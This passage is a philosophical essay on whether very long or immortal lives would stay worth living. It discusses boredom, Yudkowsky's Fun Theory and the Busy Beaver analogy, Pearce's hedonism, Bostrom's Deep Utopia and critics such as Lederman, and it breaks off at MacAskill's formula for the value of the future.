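In *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, Oskam and Buben (2026) accept Scheffler's stricter definition and argue that even people who could never die would have reasons to value things. They draw on Henri Bergson's idea that people experience time as a continuous flow and divide it into stages only when they reflect on it. Children become adults gradually, and immortals could look back on periods of their lives just as mortals do. Death usually interrupts a life rather than completing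 it, like cutting Chappell's rope while several threads are still running.

Oskam and Buben point out that immortals would still face risks, because they could lose everything except life. Someone who lost another person's affection might have to live with that loss forever. They also answer that immortals would still have reasons to act promptly, because many opportunities have deadlines. Nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have ended, and an immortal father who wants to see his child's first steps has to be there when they happen.

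These examples refute the claim that immortals would never have a reason to act now. But Scheffler had already granted that immortality would leave some kinds of temporal scarcity in place. He thought it would remove the most important kind, and a few deadlines don't show that he was wrong. Oskam and Buben's answer about risk also has an awkward consequence, because a loss that can never end is a reason not to want immortality. They claim only that an immortal life would be as desirable as any other, and they add that many lives are not very desirable.

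### Many generations and thousand-year lives

Williams and Scheffler were writing about one person who lives forever. Newberry's Earth-only future consists of 10^14 lives of about a century each, which is too short for Williams's argument to apply. Each generation would have its own projects and would see *Hamlet* for the first time. Scheffler's argument does not count against this future either. He thinks people's confidence in their values depends far more on others surviving them than on their own survival. He supports this claim by imagining a world in which no more children are born.

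If people lived for 1,000 years instead, the same future would contain 10^13 lives. Many of these people might become bored, but we can't tell from Williams's argument whether they would, because it implies only that interest runs out eventually. The figure of 300 years comes from a play. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think 300 years is far too short to make boredom inevitable, and they know of no reason why people with wide interests should become bored as Elina did.

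On the total view, boredom after several centuries would not greatly reduce the value of the future if people could choose when to stop living and others took their place. Boredom matters more on the person-affecting view, because people who exist anyway would benefit from a long future partly by living longer themselves. If they would lose interest in life after 500 years, a million extra years would be worth no more to them than the first few hundred, and they should not give up or risk much more for the million years than for the first few hundred.

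## Yudkowsky's Fun Theory: whether novelty runs out

How soon people with very long lives would get bored depends partly on how much there is to do. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a simulated man called Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before taking up woodwork, he proved new results in group theory, wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the human brain. Each pursuit absorbed him completely, because software attached to his mind gives him new interests at random intervals.

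The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, found the passage horrifying. He took it to mean that after a little mathematics, a few operas and the mystery of consciousness, nothing better than table legs would remain. (One reader answered that Peer's software picks tasks at random and that woodwork merely happened to follow harder ones, which seems the more natural reading.)

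*Fun Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, describes its subject as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. Yudkowsky uses "fun space" to mean all the activities a given mind could find both new and worth doing. He asked whether those activities would run out, whereas Williams had argued that a person of settled character would run out of interests.

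### Learning uses up fun

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one learns several general ideas while solving it, for instance that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. The second scrambled cube is less fun because she enjoyed learning these ideas and can't learn them again. A larger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, would probably teach her less than the first did.

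Smarter minds generalise faster, so they exhaust a given set of problems sooner. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore any human. It seems to follow that Peer should make himself less intelligent, so that every table leg is a new challenge.

Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. The problems that are fun for a mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind improves, some problems become trivial, while others go from impossible to very hard. Group theory, for example, is easier to invent after solving the cube. He thought humans had clearly gained more than they lost, since they have many more kinds of fun than chimpanzees do.

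Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he has since marked as obsolete, claimed that fun space seems to grow exponentially with intelligence. He admitted that he could not prove this mathematically, and by 2008 he was relying on a much weaker assumption. A mind of N bits can represent about 2^N problems, and he supposed that fun space might grow only as N². That would be 100 fun problems out of 1,024 when N is 10, and 10,000 out of about 10^30 when N is 100. He thought that even if nearly all problems were dull or repeated old lessons, fun space would still hold far more than a mind of fixed ability could use.

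If N is 10^14, roughly the number of connections between neurons in a human brain, then N² is 10^28, and someone who did one new thing every second would need 3 × 10^20 years to finish. But Yudkowsky's assumption covers only how fast fun space grows, which doesn't determine how large it is. If the true number of activities is N² divided by 10^20, they would last about three years at that pace. Yudkowsky also made a better argument, that all of humanity's science, stories, games and relationships, with duplicates removed, probably would not fit into one brain.

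Even so, a mind that never grows can't have infinitely many new experiences. With N bits it has at most 2^N states, so given unlimited time it must repeat itself. It could forget and enjoy the same things again, but Yudkowsky preferred growth. He expected people to move to a higher level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of the fun available at their present one. He compared the regret they might feel at leaving the rest behind to his own wish to kill every monster in a computer game.

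Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to state the question formally. They defined a function that takes a mind and a piece of information, each written as a number. The function is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before or enjoys the process. A biologist who finds a new beetle by routine methods has what they call novelty fun. Someone who hears a familiar song in a different mood has process fun, and someone washing the dishes usually has neither.

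A person's fun space is infinite if the function is true of infinitely many pieces of information. Ziesche and Yampolskiy thought that an infinite amount of information exists, but they could not prove that an infinite amount of it is fun for anyone. Their definition is also too broad, because it counts every new thing a person can understand as fun, including the next page of a telephone directory. They noted that many novelties are boring. A better function would need a condition that excludes these, but it is hard to say what would meet that condition without already knowing how large fun space is.

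### The Busy Beaver analogy

If mathematics contained only a limited number of insights as deep as those in the Rubik's Cube, people who had found them all would be left with shallower ones, and finally with facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. Yudkowsky answered that any list of known insights must be finite, but that this doesn't show that the list is complete. He cited the Busy Beaver problem as positive evidence that deep insights never run out.

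A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. Starting from a blank tape, BB(N) is the largest number of steps that any machine with N states and two symbols can take before stopping. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

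No program can compute BB(N) for every N. If one could, running an N-state machine for BB(N) steps would show whether it ever stops, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all machines.

Yudkowsky inferred that each new record-holder probably shows a new and interesting kind of behaviour. Given infinite time, a mind could discover all of them, and no earlier insight or general summary would make later ones redundant. He called this suggestive but not conclusive. The time required is unimaginably long, and the analogy with fun is loose. He also expected readers to object that an eternity spent on slightly larger Turing machines does not sound adventurous.

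In 2008 the fifth value was still a conjecture. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is 47,176,870. The computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines. General methods settled all but 13 of them, and each of the 13 needed its own proof. One runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it enters a repeating loop, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. This fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well, because a modest set of methods settled almost all the machines but about one in 14 million was still a surprise.

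Novelty could also end because the next problem is too hard. A six-state machine called Antihydra generates a sequence of numbers starting with 8. If a number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2, and if it is odd, the machine triples it, subtracts 1 and halves the result. It stops only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody can prove it, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem in number theory. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of the sixth Busy Beaver number.

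Yudkowsky was able to cite a lower bound for the sixth busy beaver number with 2,880 digits. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), a bound from 2022 has too many digits to write down even with one on every atom in the universe, and an anonymous contributor raised the bound twice more in June 2025. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the volunteers who solved the fifth case, lists 608 six-state machines as unsettled. If some of these are beyond any human proof, people would have to become cleverer to enjoy that part of an infinite supply of novelty.

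### Copied insights and invented puzzles

One reader of *Complex Novelty* imagined people learning to copy insights from brain to brain. To be fun, an insight would then have to be new to everyone, not just to the person having it. Ten billion people would share one stock of insights, which could run out ten billion times faster. They could still learn things the slow way, but the reader thought this would feel like pretending.

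Yudkowsky's own *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) gives this objection some support. According to one of the laws, a shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it. But people enjoy crosswords even when the answers are on the next page, and another reader remembered working out the Rubik's Cube, long after others had solved it, as the highlight of seventh grade. Copying would probably spoil the pleasure of being first but leave much of the pleasure of working things out.

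The reader who worried about copying also doubted that the universe has enough natural problems for everyone, and could not see why solving another arbitrary mathematical problem would be better than making another table leg. Yudkowsky can answer that the problem may teach something new and the table leg will not. But learning is only one reason to work on a problem. People also study the brain because they want to cure diseases, and they would have no such reason to solve a puzzle invented to keep them busy.

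In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky asked whether purely abstract problems could hold anyone's interest for a million years. He proposed giving people emotional rewards at many stages of solving a problem, much as eating gives pleasure through taste, smell and chewing. He admitted that a drive to solve puzzles would be arbitrary, but so is the human taste for fat. Some people already have such a drive. Blanchard and colleagues report that hundreds of people, most without an academic post, joined the search for the fifth Busy Beaver value, which has no obvious practical use.

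### How fast a life can keep improving

People might tire of a life that stays equally good, even if it contains plenty of new things. Yudkowsky mentioned studies in which lottery winners, after a few years or even months, rated themselves no happier than average. People also tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have, so a gain of the same size each year might eventually feel like nothing. In 2009 he asked how long a life could keep improving by a fixed percentage every year.

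He began, half in jest, with physical pleasure. Suppose that an orgasm releases one extra microgram of neurotransmitter, and that the chemical is as dense as water. A ball of that density collapses into a black hole at about 10^8 times the mass of the Sun, or roughly 10^47 micrograms. If pleasure grows by 10% a year, it reaches this limit after

47 ÷ log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 1,135 years.

A digital brain might store the intensity of pleasure as a number instead. The standard 64-bit format goes up to about 10^308, which allows just under 7,500 years of 10% annual growth. It keeps only about 16 significant figures, so after about 400 years an ordinary human pleasure would be lost to rounding. The format is easy to extend, since one more bit in the exponent doubles the available time. But storing a larger number may not make anyone feel more pleasure, and Yudkowsky said he did not know what would.

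Hanson defended his example of compound interest by replying that no known law limits the economic value of an atom. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that a small memory card could hold a list of the first 10,000 Busy Beaver champions, and that he could understand a mathematician who valued that list above the rest of the observable universe. But he added that nobody could enjoy the list without unlimited computing power.

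He then supposed that the value of a life grows only as the cube of the brain's size. For life to improve by 2% a year, the brain would have to grow by about 0.66% a year, or tenfold every 350 years. At that rate it would use up the observable universe's 10^80 atoms in around 28,000 years, which he took as the longest possible life. That figure assumes the brain starts as a single atom, but a human brain already has about 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. Having fewer people would hardly extend this limit, because ten times as much matter per person adds only 350 years.

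A mind that grew by a fixed amount each year could last far longer. If it added one human brain's worth of matter annually, it would take about 10^54 years to reach the same number of atoms, and the last stars would have burned out long before then. Yudkowsky thought that, under many theories of cosmology, people who were content with this rate could live until the end of the universe, and that each couple could also have two children. If the size of minds and the number of people both grow in proportion to time, the total matter needed grows as the square of time. He believed that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could support growth as the cube of time.

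One reader objected that, under current physics, the information a sphere can hold grows only with the square of its radius, not the cube, because anything denser becomes a black hole. Growth with the square would still be possible, but no kind of growth could continue forever in the finite region that humanity can reach.

Yudkowsky concluded that how long people can live depends on the rate of improvement they require. If their accumulating memories force their minds to grow exponentially, they can probably expect thousands of years rather than endless life, though he thought those years would be merry. He kept a small hope that physics is incomplete in some helpful way. He also said that he now wants one more day of life rather than eternity as such, and that he expects to want the same tomorrow.

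Probably no one needs a 2% improvement every year. Many people in late middle age don't want to die, even though their lives are no longer getting better. The requirement is also not very demanding over the lifespans that most writers on boredom discuss. A person who improved by 2% a year for 1,000 years would end with a mind about 740 times its original size.

Under the cube rule, doubling the size of one mind would make its life eight times as good, while using the same matter for a second mind would only double the total. On the total view, the best use of a galaxy might therefore be one enormous person, a consequence Yudkowsky did not pursue. Counts of human-sized minds, such as Newberry's, would then be a poor guide to what the future could be worth.

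### Should people stay capable of boredom?

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as a quality whose loss would destroy most of the expected value of the future. On this view, removing boredom would be a bad way to deal with running out of novelty. Yudkowsky thinks people should get bored with playing the same level of a video game until the end of time, even if the colours on the screen change slightly, but not with breathing or with changing their beliefs to fit the evidence.

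Yudkowsky argues that not every intelligent being would keep seeking novelty, even though exploring is useful. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would look for better methods at first, but search less as improvements became rarer, and finally use the best method it had found over and over. Aliens who enjoyed games but lacked our kind of boredom might forever replay the most exciting level ever discovered. Humans probably evolved boredom because exploring helped their ancestors, but Yudkowsky thinks humans now value novelty for its own sake.

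Several readers suspected that Yudkowsky was describing his own tastes. Many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and some can play Mario Kart thousands of times. Interest also recovers when pleasures are spaced out, as Fischer had argued. One reader added that people who need ever more complex games would use far more energy than people who like bowling, so with equal shares of energy the bowlers could enjoy themselves for longer. These objections show that people need different amounts of novelty, but not that they can do without it, because even a keen bowler does other things during the week.

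The British philosopher David Pearce would change people's feelings instead. Ziesche and Yampolskiy attribute to him the view that technology will make boredom "neurochemically impossible", and add that uninterrupted dishwashing would then be continuous fun. In an interview with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce says he would prefer to edit genes so that people are born with a higher normal level of happiness. The crudest method would be to stimulate the brain's reward system with electrodes, which rats will do to themselves until they collapse from exhaustion.

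Pearce suggests that if human feelings now run from −10 to +10, they might one day run from +70 to +100. A dull task would still feel worse than an interesting one, so people would have a reason to move on, but nobody would ever feel bad. Some critics say that meaning matters more than happiness. Pearce answers that intensely pleasurable experiences usually seem more meaningful and that depression tends to drain life of meaning.

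If feeling +70 instead of +90 is enough to make people try something new, they could have all the variety that Yudkowsky wants without unpleasant boredom. Yudkowsky accepts some changes of this kind, and said he would delete people's inherited tendency to drift back to a fixed level of happiness. The dispute is about someone who feels +100 while washing dishes forever.

*Against Against Boredom*, a post on LessWrong, describes an artificial agent with an adjustable constant in its reward. If the constant were set high enough, the agent would feel endless bliss even though its situation had not improved. A reply to the post argues that removing boredom would be wrong because it would serve people's feelings and not their well-being. Hedonists and objective-goods theorists disagree about the blissful dishwasher, as they do about the woman in the bliss machine.

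Public opinion seems to be against the hedonist. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports a poll in which 72% of people would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Pearce blames much of the resistance to his ideas on a bias towards the status quo. He imagines humanity meeting aliens who have long lived in bliss, and doubts that more than a few people would urge them to bring suffering back. He is probably right, but someone could be glad that the aliens do not suffer and still think it a pity if they spent their lives only washing dishes.

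The disagreement could greatly change the value of a long future. Pearce says that classical utilitarianism, which counts pleasure as well as pain, seems to require turning all matter and energy into pure bliss. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost most of its value. Pearce does not want it either. As a negative utilitarian, he gives priority to ending suffering. He says he would press a switch that ended all suffering even if it also ended life, though in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. He therefore does not see future bliss as a reason to make sacrifices for humanity's survival.

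### Futures that people could want

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for working on Fun Theory. He wrote, in a passage that LessWrong quotes, that if nobody can imagine a future in which anyone would want to live, this "may drain off motivation to work on the project". George Orwell had complained that the usual portrayals of the Christian heaven would attract nobody, and Yudkowsky thought science fiction could have the same effect. If even Egan could imagine nothing better than carving table legs, Yudkowsky was not surprised that few people arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival.

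*31 Laws of Fun* is Yudkowsky's advice to authors who want to describe a eutopia, a very good future that people would want to live in. He tells them to imagine a typical day for someone who is already used to living there. An exhausted peasant will be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but may feel differently two months later. Yudkowsky says authors should remove drudgery but keep difficult challenges, because making a game easier does not always make it better. He also says that actions should have lasting consequences, because a series of unconnected games, however good, is not a life story.

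Other laws concern the company people keep. Yudkowsky would keep vastly superior minds out of ordinary people's way, because most people dislike being overshadowed. He thinks competing with billions of other humans is discouraging too. Our ancestors lived in bands of about 50, where a person had a much better chance of being the best at something. Unlike Pearce, whose priorities are nearly the reverse, Yudkowsky also advises changing people's surroundings before altering their minds, because altering minds is harder and raises more ethical problems.

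Some of this advice fits badly with the claim about motivation. According to another law, a truly better world would shock people from the present, just as parts of today's world would horrify Benjamin Franklin. If so, a future that everyone now finds attractive is probably not the best one. Yudkowsky also warns that imagining a much better world in detail can be emotionally draining, so the exercise might weaken the motivation it is meant to protect.

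Yudkowsky gave no evidence of how much people's willingness to work for the future depends on being able to picture it. One reader objected that it is easy to describe a future far better than the present without working out how brains might represent pleasure in the year 12,000. This seems right, since the people who eradicated smallpox did not need a theory of how later generations would enjoy themselves.

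## Bostrom's Deep Utopia: purpose when no work is needed

Yudkowsky wanted a good future to contain difficult challenges whose results last. Such challenges would be hard to provide if machines did everything better than people. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asked what would give people's lives a point if humanity built these machines safely and used them well.

Bostrom's imagined world has reached technological maturity, meaning its inhabitants control nature about as fully as anyone could. They have more than enough of everything and hardly ever die. They also have "autopotency", the power to change their own minds and feelings directly. According to *New Book Summary*, a newsletter digest of the book, a few things stay scarce, including status, since not everyone can be the most admired person. Bostrom sets aside the political problems of reaching such a world and assumes that people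 have already solved them.

### Losing a job and losing every practical reason

Most discussions of automation concern paid work. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks it a relatively superficial problem. People without jobs can still cook, learn Italian or coach a football team. Bostrom thinks they would need a leisure culture that encouraged hobbies, conversation and the arts and cared less about usefulness. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* quotes a gloomier view from John Maynard Keynes, who thought that no country could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread". He found the behaviour of the wealthy classes, who already had such leisure, very depressing.

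"Deep redundancy" also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. A retiree may still run in the rain to keep fit. If tiny robots can condition her muscles while she sleeps, she has no reason to run unless she enjoys it. She also doesn't need to study Italian if a machine can edit the language into her brain. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody's effort is needed as a means to anything.

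Bostrom doubts that even raising a child is an exception. The philosopher Harvey Lederman summarises the argument in his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. A robot could teach the child to read without ever losing patience, so a parent who will sometimes snap at the child is being selfish by insisting on doing the work. Parenting also could not fill a very long life, as the writer Calum Chace notes in his review. Twenty years of it would be only 2% of a life of 1,000 years.

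Lederman thinks the argument may fail for everyday care, because a child's small needs are not like a mortal disease, and the good of a family looking after one another might outweigh the robot's greater skill. That seems right for a bedtime story, which a child may want from her father even if he reads badly, but wrong for diagnosing meningitis.

### Bostrom's five answers

Bostrom offers what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence" against futility. Each is meant for people whom the simpler ones leave dissatisfied.

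Pleasure is the simplest. People who can alter their minds could feel blissful all the time, without the hangovers and addictions that come with drugs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a new parent and the excitement of Einstein first glimpsing relativity. If she misses having a purpose, she can alter her mind again to feel that she has one.

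The standard objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an experience machine. It would make a person believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse the machine, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience. Bostrom's walker is better off than the woman in the tank, since the woods are real and she has no false beliefs about them. But she hasn't done anything to be excited about, and she feels purposeful without having a purpose.

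Richer experience would at least give people something to take pleasure in. They could acquire the taste of a great literary critic, or minds able to enjoy art far beyond anything humans have made. In a line that Chace quotes, Bostrom writes that with enough aesthetic sensitivity "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks". People could also contemplate scientific truths that machines had discovered. This is a much better life than plain bliss, and a hedonist and an objective-goods theorist could both approve of it. However, it makes everyone a spectator, and someone who wants to write novels may not be content to read better ones.

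She could still write for the sake of writing. Bostrom calls such activities autotelic, and Daniel Smith, a blogger at The Times of Israel, includes building sandcastles, bird watching and witty banter among his suggestions for people who are easily bored. These activities have little practical use now, so they would lose little. A man who enjoys growing vegetables partly because his family will eat them would lose more. If his family would eat better vegetables without his work, his gardening would become more like building sandcastles.

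Artificial purpose adds a goal and the chance of failure. Bostrom's example is climbing Everest, which survives automation surprisingly well. Alexander points out that a climber can already hire a helicopter, but everyone regards that as cheating. Other people can also supply the goal. One person might arrange to be sad unless a friend reaches the summit, which would give the friend a real reason to climb. Alexander finds this gimmicky. A more serious problem is that anyone who cared about the sad person would want her to cancel the arrangement. Alexander prefers the more natural example of playing in a World Cup, where a whole community already cares about the result.

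Ties to other people and traditions can provide purpose without such contrivance. A woman may value a scarf because her brother knitted it, even if a machine could knit a better one. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot can't do that for them. Bostrom also suggests religious ritual, since nobody can fast on Yom Kippur on someone else's behalf. Alexander worries that vastly cleverer people might find out which religion, if any, is true. Worship would lose its point if they found that none is, and certainty that one is true might make going to church feel like a routine obligation.

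His worry does not apply to the cases of the scarf and the grandmother. This seems to be Bostrom's best answer, because in these cases people want a particular person to do something. Its weakness is that such tasks are small. Few people could organise a life of several centuries around remembering their grandmothers, and a friend who has no troubles needs much less from her friends.

### Bored people and boring lives

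Bostrom also considers Peer, a character in *Permutation City* who makes table legs. As Chace summarises the point, people with autopotency could abolish boredom but not boringness. Peer's software removes the feeling of boredom, but Bostrom treats whether his life is boring as a fact about the life that Peer's enthusiasm does not change.

To explain why anyone should care about being interesting in this objective sense, Bostrom first offers a hypothesis much like the evolutionary explanation of boredom (quoted in a review on steve.blog, 2024). If nothing useful were left to learn, the inherited instinct to explore would no longer serve its function. But Bostrom also compares some values to flywheels, because people can keep wanting a thing for itself after the original reason has gone.

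Interestingness may be scarcer than pleasure. A one-year-old with her first toy xylophone learns more than an adult at a lecture, and Bostrom expects that each additional year of a very long life would soon bring less that is new. For civilisation as a whole, he forecasts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the time machines become superintelligent, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then gradually fall below its level in even the stagnant periods of history. By then, people or machines may have made all the most important discoveries.

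The steve.blog reviewer calls this forecast "patently false". He argues that every idea recombines earlier ones, so the number of possible pairings grows exponentially and nobody will ever finish. In fact, the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of ideas, although the number of combinations of any size doubles with each new idea. But Bostrom could accept all of this. He allows that small discoveries might continue, and having many combinations doesn't mean that many of them matter as much as evolution or relativity. Yudkowsky's Busy Beaver argument is more relevant because it concerns insights that no earlier insight makes redundant. Neither argument shows how many important discoveries remain, and Bostrom's estimate of a decade is also a guess.

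A decline in great discoveries would affect most lives very little, because hardly anyone alive today will make one. Bostrom observes that how interesting a life is depends on the scale at which we look at it. Almost nobody adds anything noticeable to civilisation as a whole, but a woman can be the funniest person in her family whatever machines have discovered. He also warns against confusing a good life with a good story, since interesting times are often horrible for the people living through them. He compares life after the last great discovery to a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns from the same pieces.

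Repeatable pleasures, as Fischer called them, need not decline at all. Bostrom's example is a cup of tea, and he supposes that the 162,330th, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. (That is a little over two cups a day. It is also one more than the number of table legs Peer had made, which is presumably a joke.)

The value of a long future depends partly on how much people need novelty. If life is good mostly because of great discoveries, and these end within a decade or so of superintelligence, a billion more years would add little. But if life is good mostly because of tea, music and friends, each century can be worth about as much as the one before.

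### Meaning without being useful

Bostrom treats purpose and meaning as different problems. Someone with a chess match on Saturday has a purpose for the week, but few people would say the match gives her life meaning. Artificial goals can restore purpose fairly easily, while meaning seems to require that a person's life be connected to something important.

He begins with the theory of Thaddeus Metz, the philosopher who used Mother Teresa's work to argue that a bored person's life could still be meaningful. Hammerton explains that on Metz's view a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Mother Teresa would fail this test in deep utopia, where machines would have cured her patients before she arrived. Bostrom replies that she could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more good things to appreciate, and he asks why that should not be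 enough.

Bostrom's own theory describes meaning as "encompassing transcendental purpose". As Chace explains it, the purpose must absorb much of a person's time and energy and go beyond her everyday life. It need not produce anything, so a monk who spends his life in contemplation would probably have such a purpose even if he never helps anyone.

Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend this theory against its rivals. That leaves the argument incomplete, because a defender of Metz can reply that the theory omits the part of meaning that deep utopia destroys. Bayesian Investor's blog post *deep utopia* (2024) instead points to some Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. It argues that this is a stronger answer than the ones Bostrom gives most space to. If people can live well without a grand purpose, they need not replace the one they lose. The existence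 of such traditions doesn't prove them right, but it suggests that distress at being useless comes partly from upbringing.

Lederman raises a harder problem for finding meaning through appreciation. He feels he belongs to humanity's search for knowledge because he understands enough of what the leading researchers do. The work of superintelligent machines might be as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach. He could become clever enough to follow it, but Bostrom says anyone hoping to match the machines at any task would probably have to transform themselves early and almost as fast as possible. Someone who did this might not keep the character and interests that made her want to understand the work, which was Williams's worry about Elina.

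### Whether anything can replace needed work

The strongest criticism of Bostrom applies to all five answers. The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom's thought experiment leaves out how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work, which has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. He sees a risk that humanity would become enslaved by its own ideas in a world of autonomous machines.

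Karl Marx set out a powerful version of this view in his 1844 notebooks. On Lederman's reading, Marx thought that people come to recognise themselves in one another by producing what others need, and that they fully realise their nature only in this way. Games and sandcastles could not serve this purpose, because nobody needs them.

Lederman accepts part of this. He thinks service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself, and that its disappearance would be a real loss. He is less concerned about losing discovery. If aliens turned out to have found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because what mattered was that he relieved a great deal of suffering.

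The example supports Lederman on discovery but doesn't relieve the worry about service. Fleming still made a difference to his patients because the aliens did not treat them. In deep utopia he would have made no difference to them, because the machines would have treated them anyway.

Even so, Lederman denies that the loss of service would make the world worse overall. He points out that most actual work is not much like Fleming's. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had quit his factory job in Sichuan and cycled to Tibet, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that became popular with overworked young people across China. Lederman also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease because it removes the chance to be a hero. A doctor who could cure the last sick person on Earth should do it, even though she would then have no more patients. If being needed were worth more than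 relieving need, she would have a reason to hesitate.

Lederman compares the grief that remains to what older people feel about the decline of village dialects in the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have words for every stage of preparing a chestnut, and hardly any young people speak them. The old are sorry to lose them but do not want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to feel much the same about work. He was brought up to be proud of useful achievements, and he suspects that his grandchildren will not understand what upset him.

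This comparison is convincing for people who grow up after the change. It is less reassuring for those who live through it, because they would lose something they had built their lives around. One reader of Lederman's essay doubted that most people could ever find meaning in hobbies. Lederman replied that academics may be worse at this than others because they love their jobs.

### Games and virtual worlds

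In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people with no needs would spend their time playing games, and that games are therefore the ideal occupation. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules against it so that she can play golf. By the same definition, a man who builds a house when he could have one instantly is playing a game, and so is a scientist who works out for herself an answer she could look up on a computer.

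Suits therefore goes further than Bostrom, for whom artificial purpose is one answer among five. But he also saw a difficulty, which he presents at the end of the book through the Grasshopper's vision. In it, some of the inhabitants decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines. The vision suggests that people who want to be needed may be dissatisfied even when games occupy them completely.

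John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, is more optimistic. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argued that work is bad for most people most of the time and that humanity should hasten its end. He rejected the idea that people should turn themselves into cyborgs to keep up with machines, and preferred a "virtual utopia" in which they devote themselves to games and other low-stakes activities. Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the players know they are in a game, make their own choices, and compete and make friends with real people. Danaher's utopia keeps most of what Nozick thought was missing from the machine, including the chance to become brave or patient, but it doesn't keep the chance to serve others.

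Alexander doubts that even sport would last. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in a year, the winner would be whoever was born with the right genes and never missed a session. If people could also choose their bodies, the richest competitor might buy the best one.

His objection differs from the familiar one that machines play better, to which chess is a good reply. Lederman notes that the game is more popular than ever, although Garry Kasparov lost to a computer more than twenty years ago. Another of Lederman's readers complained that computers have made championship chess a matter of technical preparation, but added that players have responded with a version that shuffles the starting position. Players in deep utopia could do the same, or agree to compete in bodies assigned by lot. Predictable results would also matter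 less to people who play for fun, just as slow runners enter marathons they know they will not win.

Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines would not intervene, so that a climber who fell could die. Alexander likes this idea but asks what should happen if a climber at the bottom of a crevasse changes her mind about being rescued. Real danger would make her climb more serious, but still not useful to anyone.

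### Whether such a future is worth having

Pleasure, beauty, friendship, understanding and self-chosen projects could survive in deep utopia, and most could improve. Lederman adds the work of shaping one's own character, which no machine can do for us. Some other goods would shrink. Parents would still read bedtime stories to their children but might do little of the teaching. Nobody could expect to be first to an important discovery, and nobody could rescue a stranger from poverty or disease.

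Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests rich experience may make up for lost meaning but never says how to weigh one against the other. The complaint is fair, but we can choose between Option A and Option B without a precise weighting. On the total view, Newberry's Earth-only future holds about a thousand times as many lives as Option B needs, so Option A would win only if the average future life were worth less than about a thousandth of a life saved today. It is hard to believe that being unnecessary could take that much value from a life full of friends, music and good health. Many retired people are not needed for much, and few people think their lives have lost nearly all their value.

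If a life without service were worth nothing, however good it was in other ways, then deep utopia would be worthless, but so would the lives of small children and many severely disabled people.

On the person-affecting view, the case for securing deep utopia depends on people who exist anyway, and they have the most to lose from becoming redundant. They also have much to gain, since they include people who are now ill, poor or stuck in jobs they hate. Someone in Lederman's position might reasonably want the change to come slowly, while a cancer patient would probably want it as soon as possible.

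## MacAskill's two factors: surviving and flourishing

Bostrom set aside the question of whether humanity would use its power well. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill thinks that it probably would not, and that we could lose more value this way than through extinction. He argues this in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell.

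MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the value of the future as the product of two factors:

expected value of the future = probability of survival × value achieved if humanity survives.

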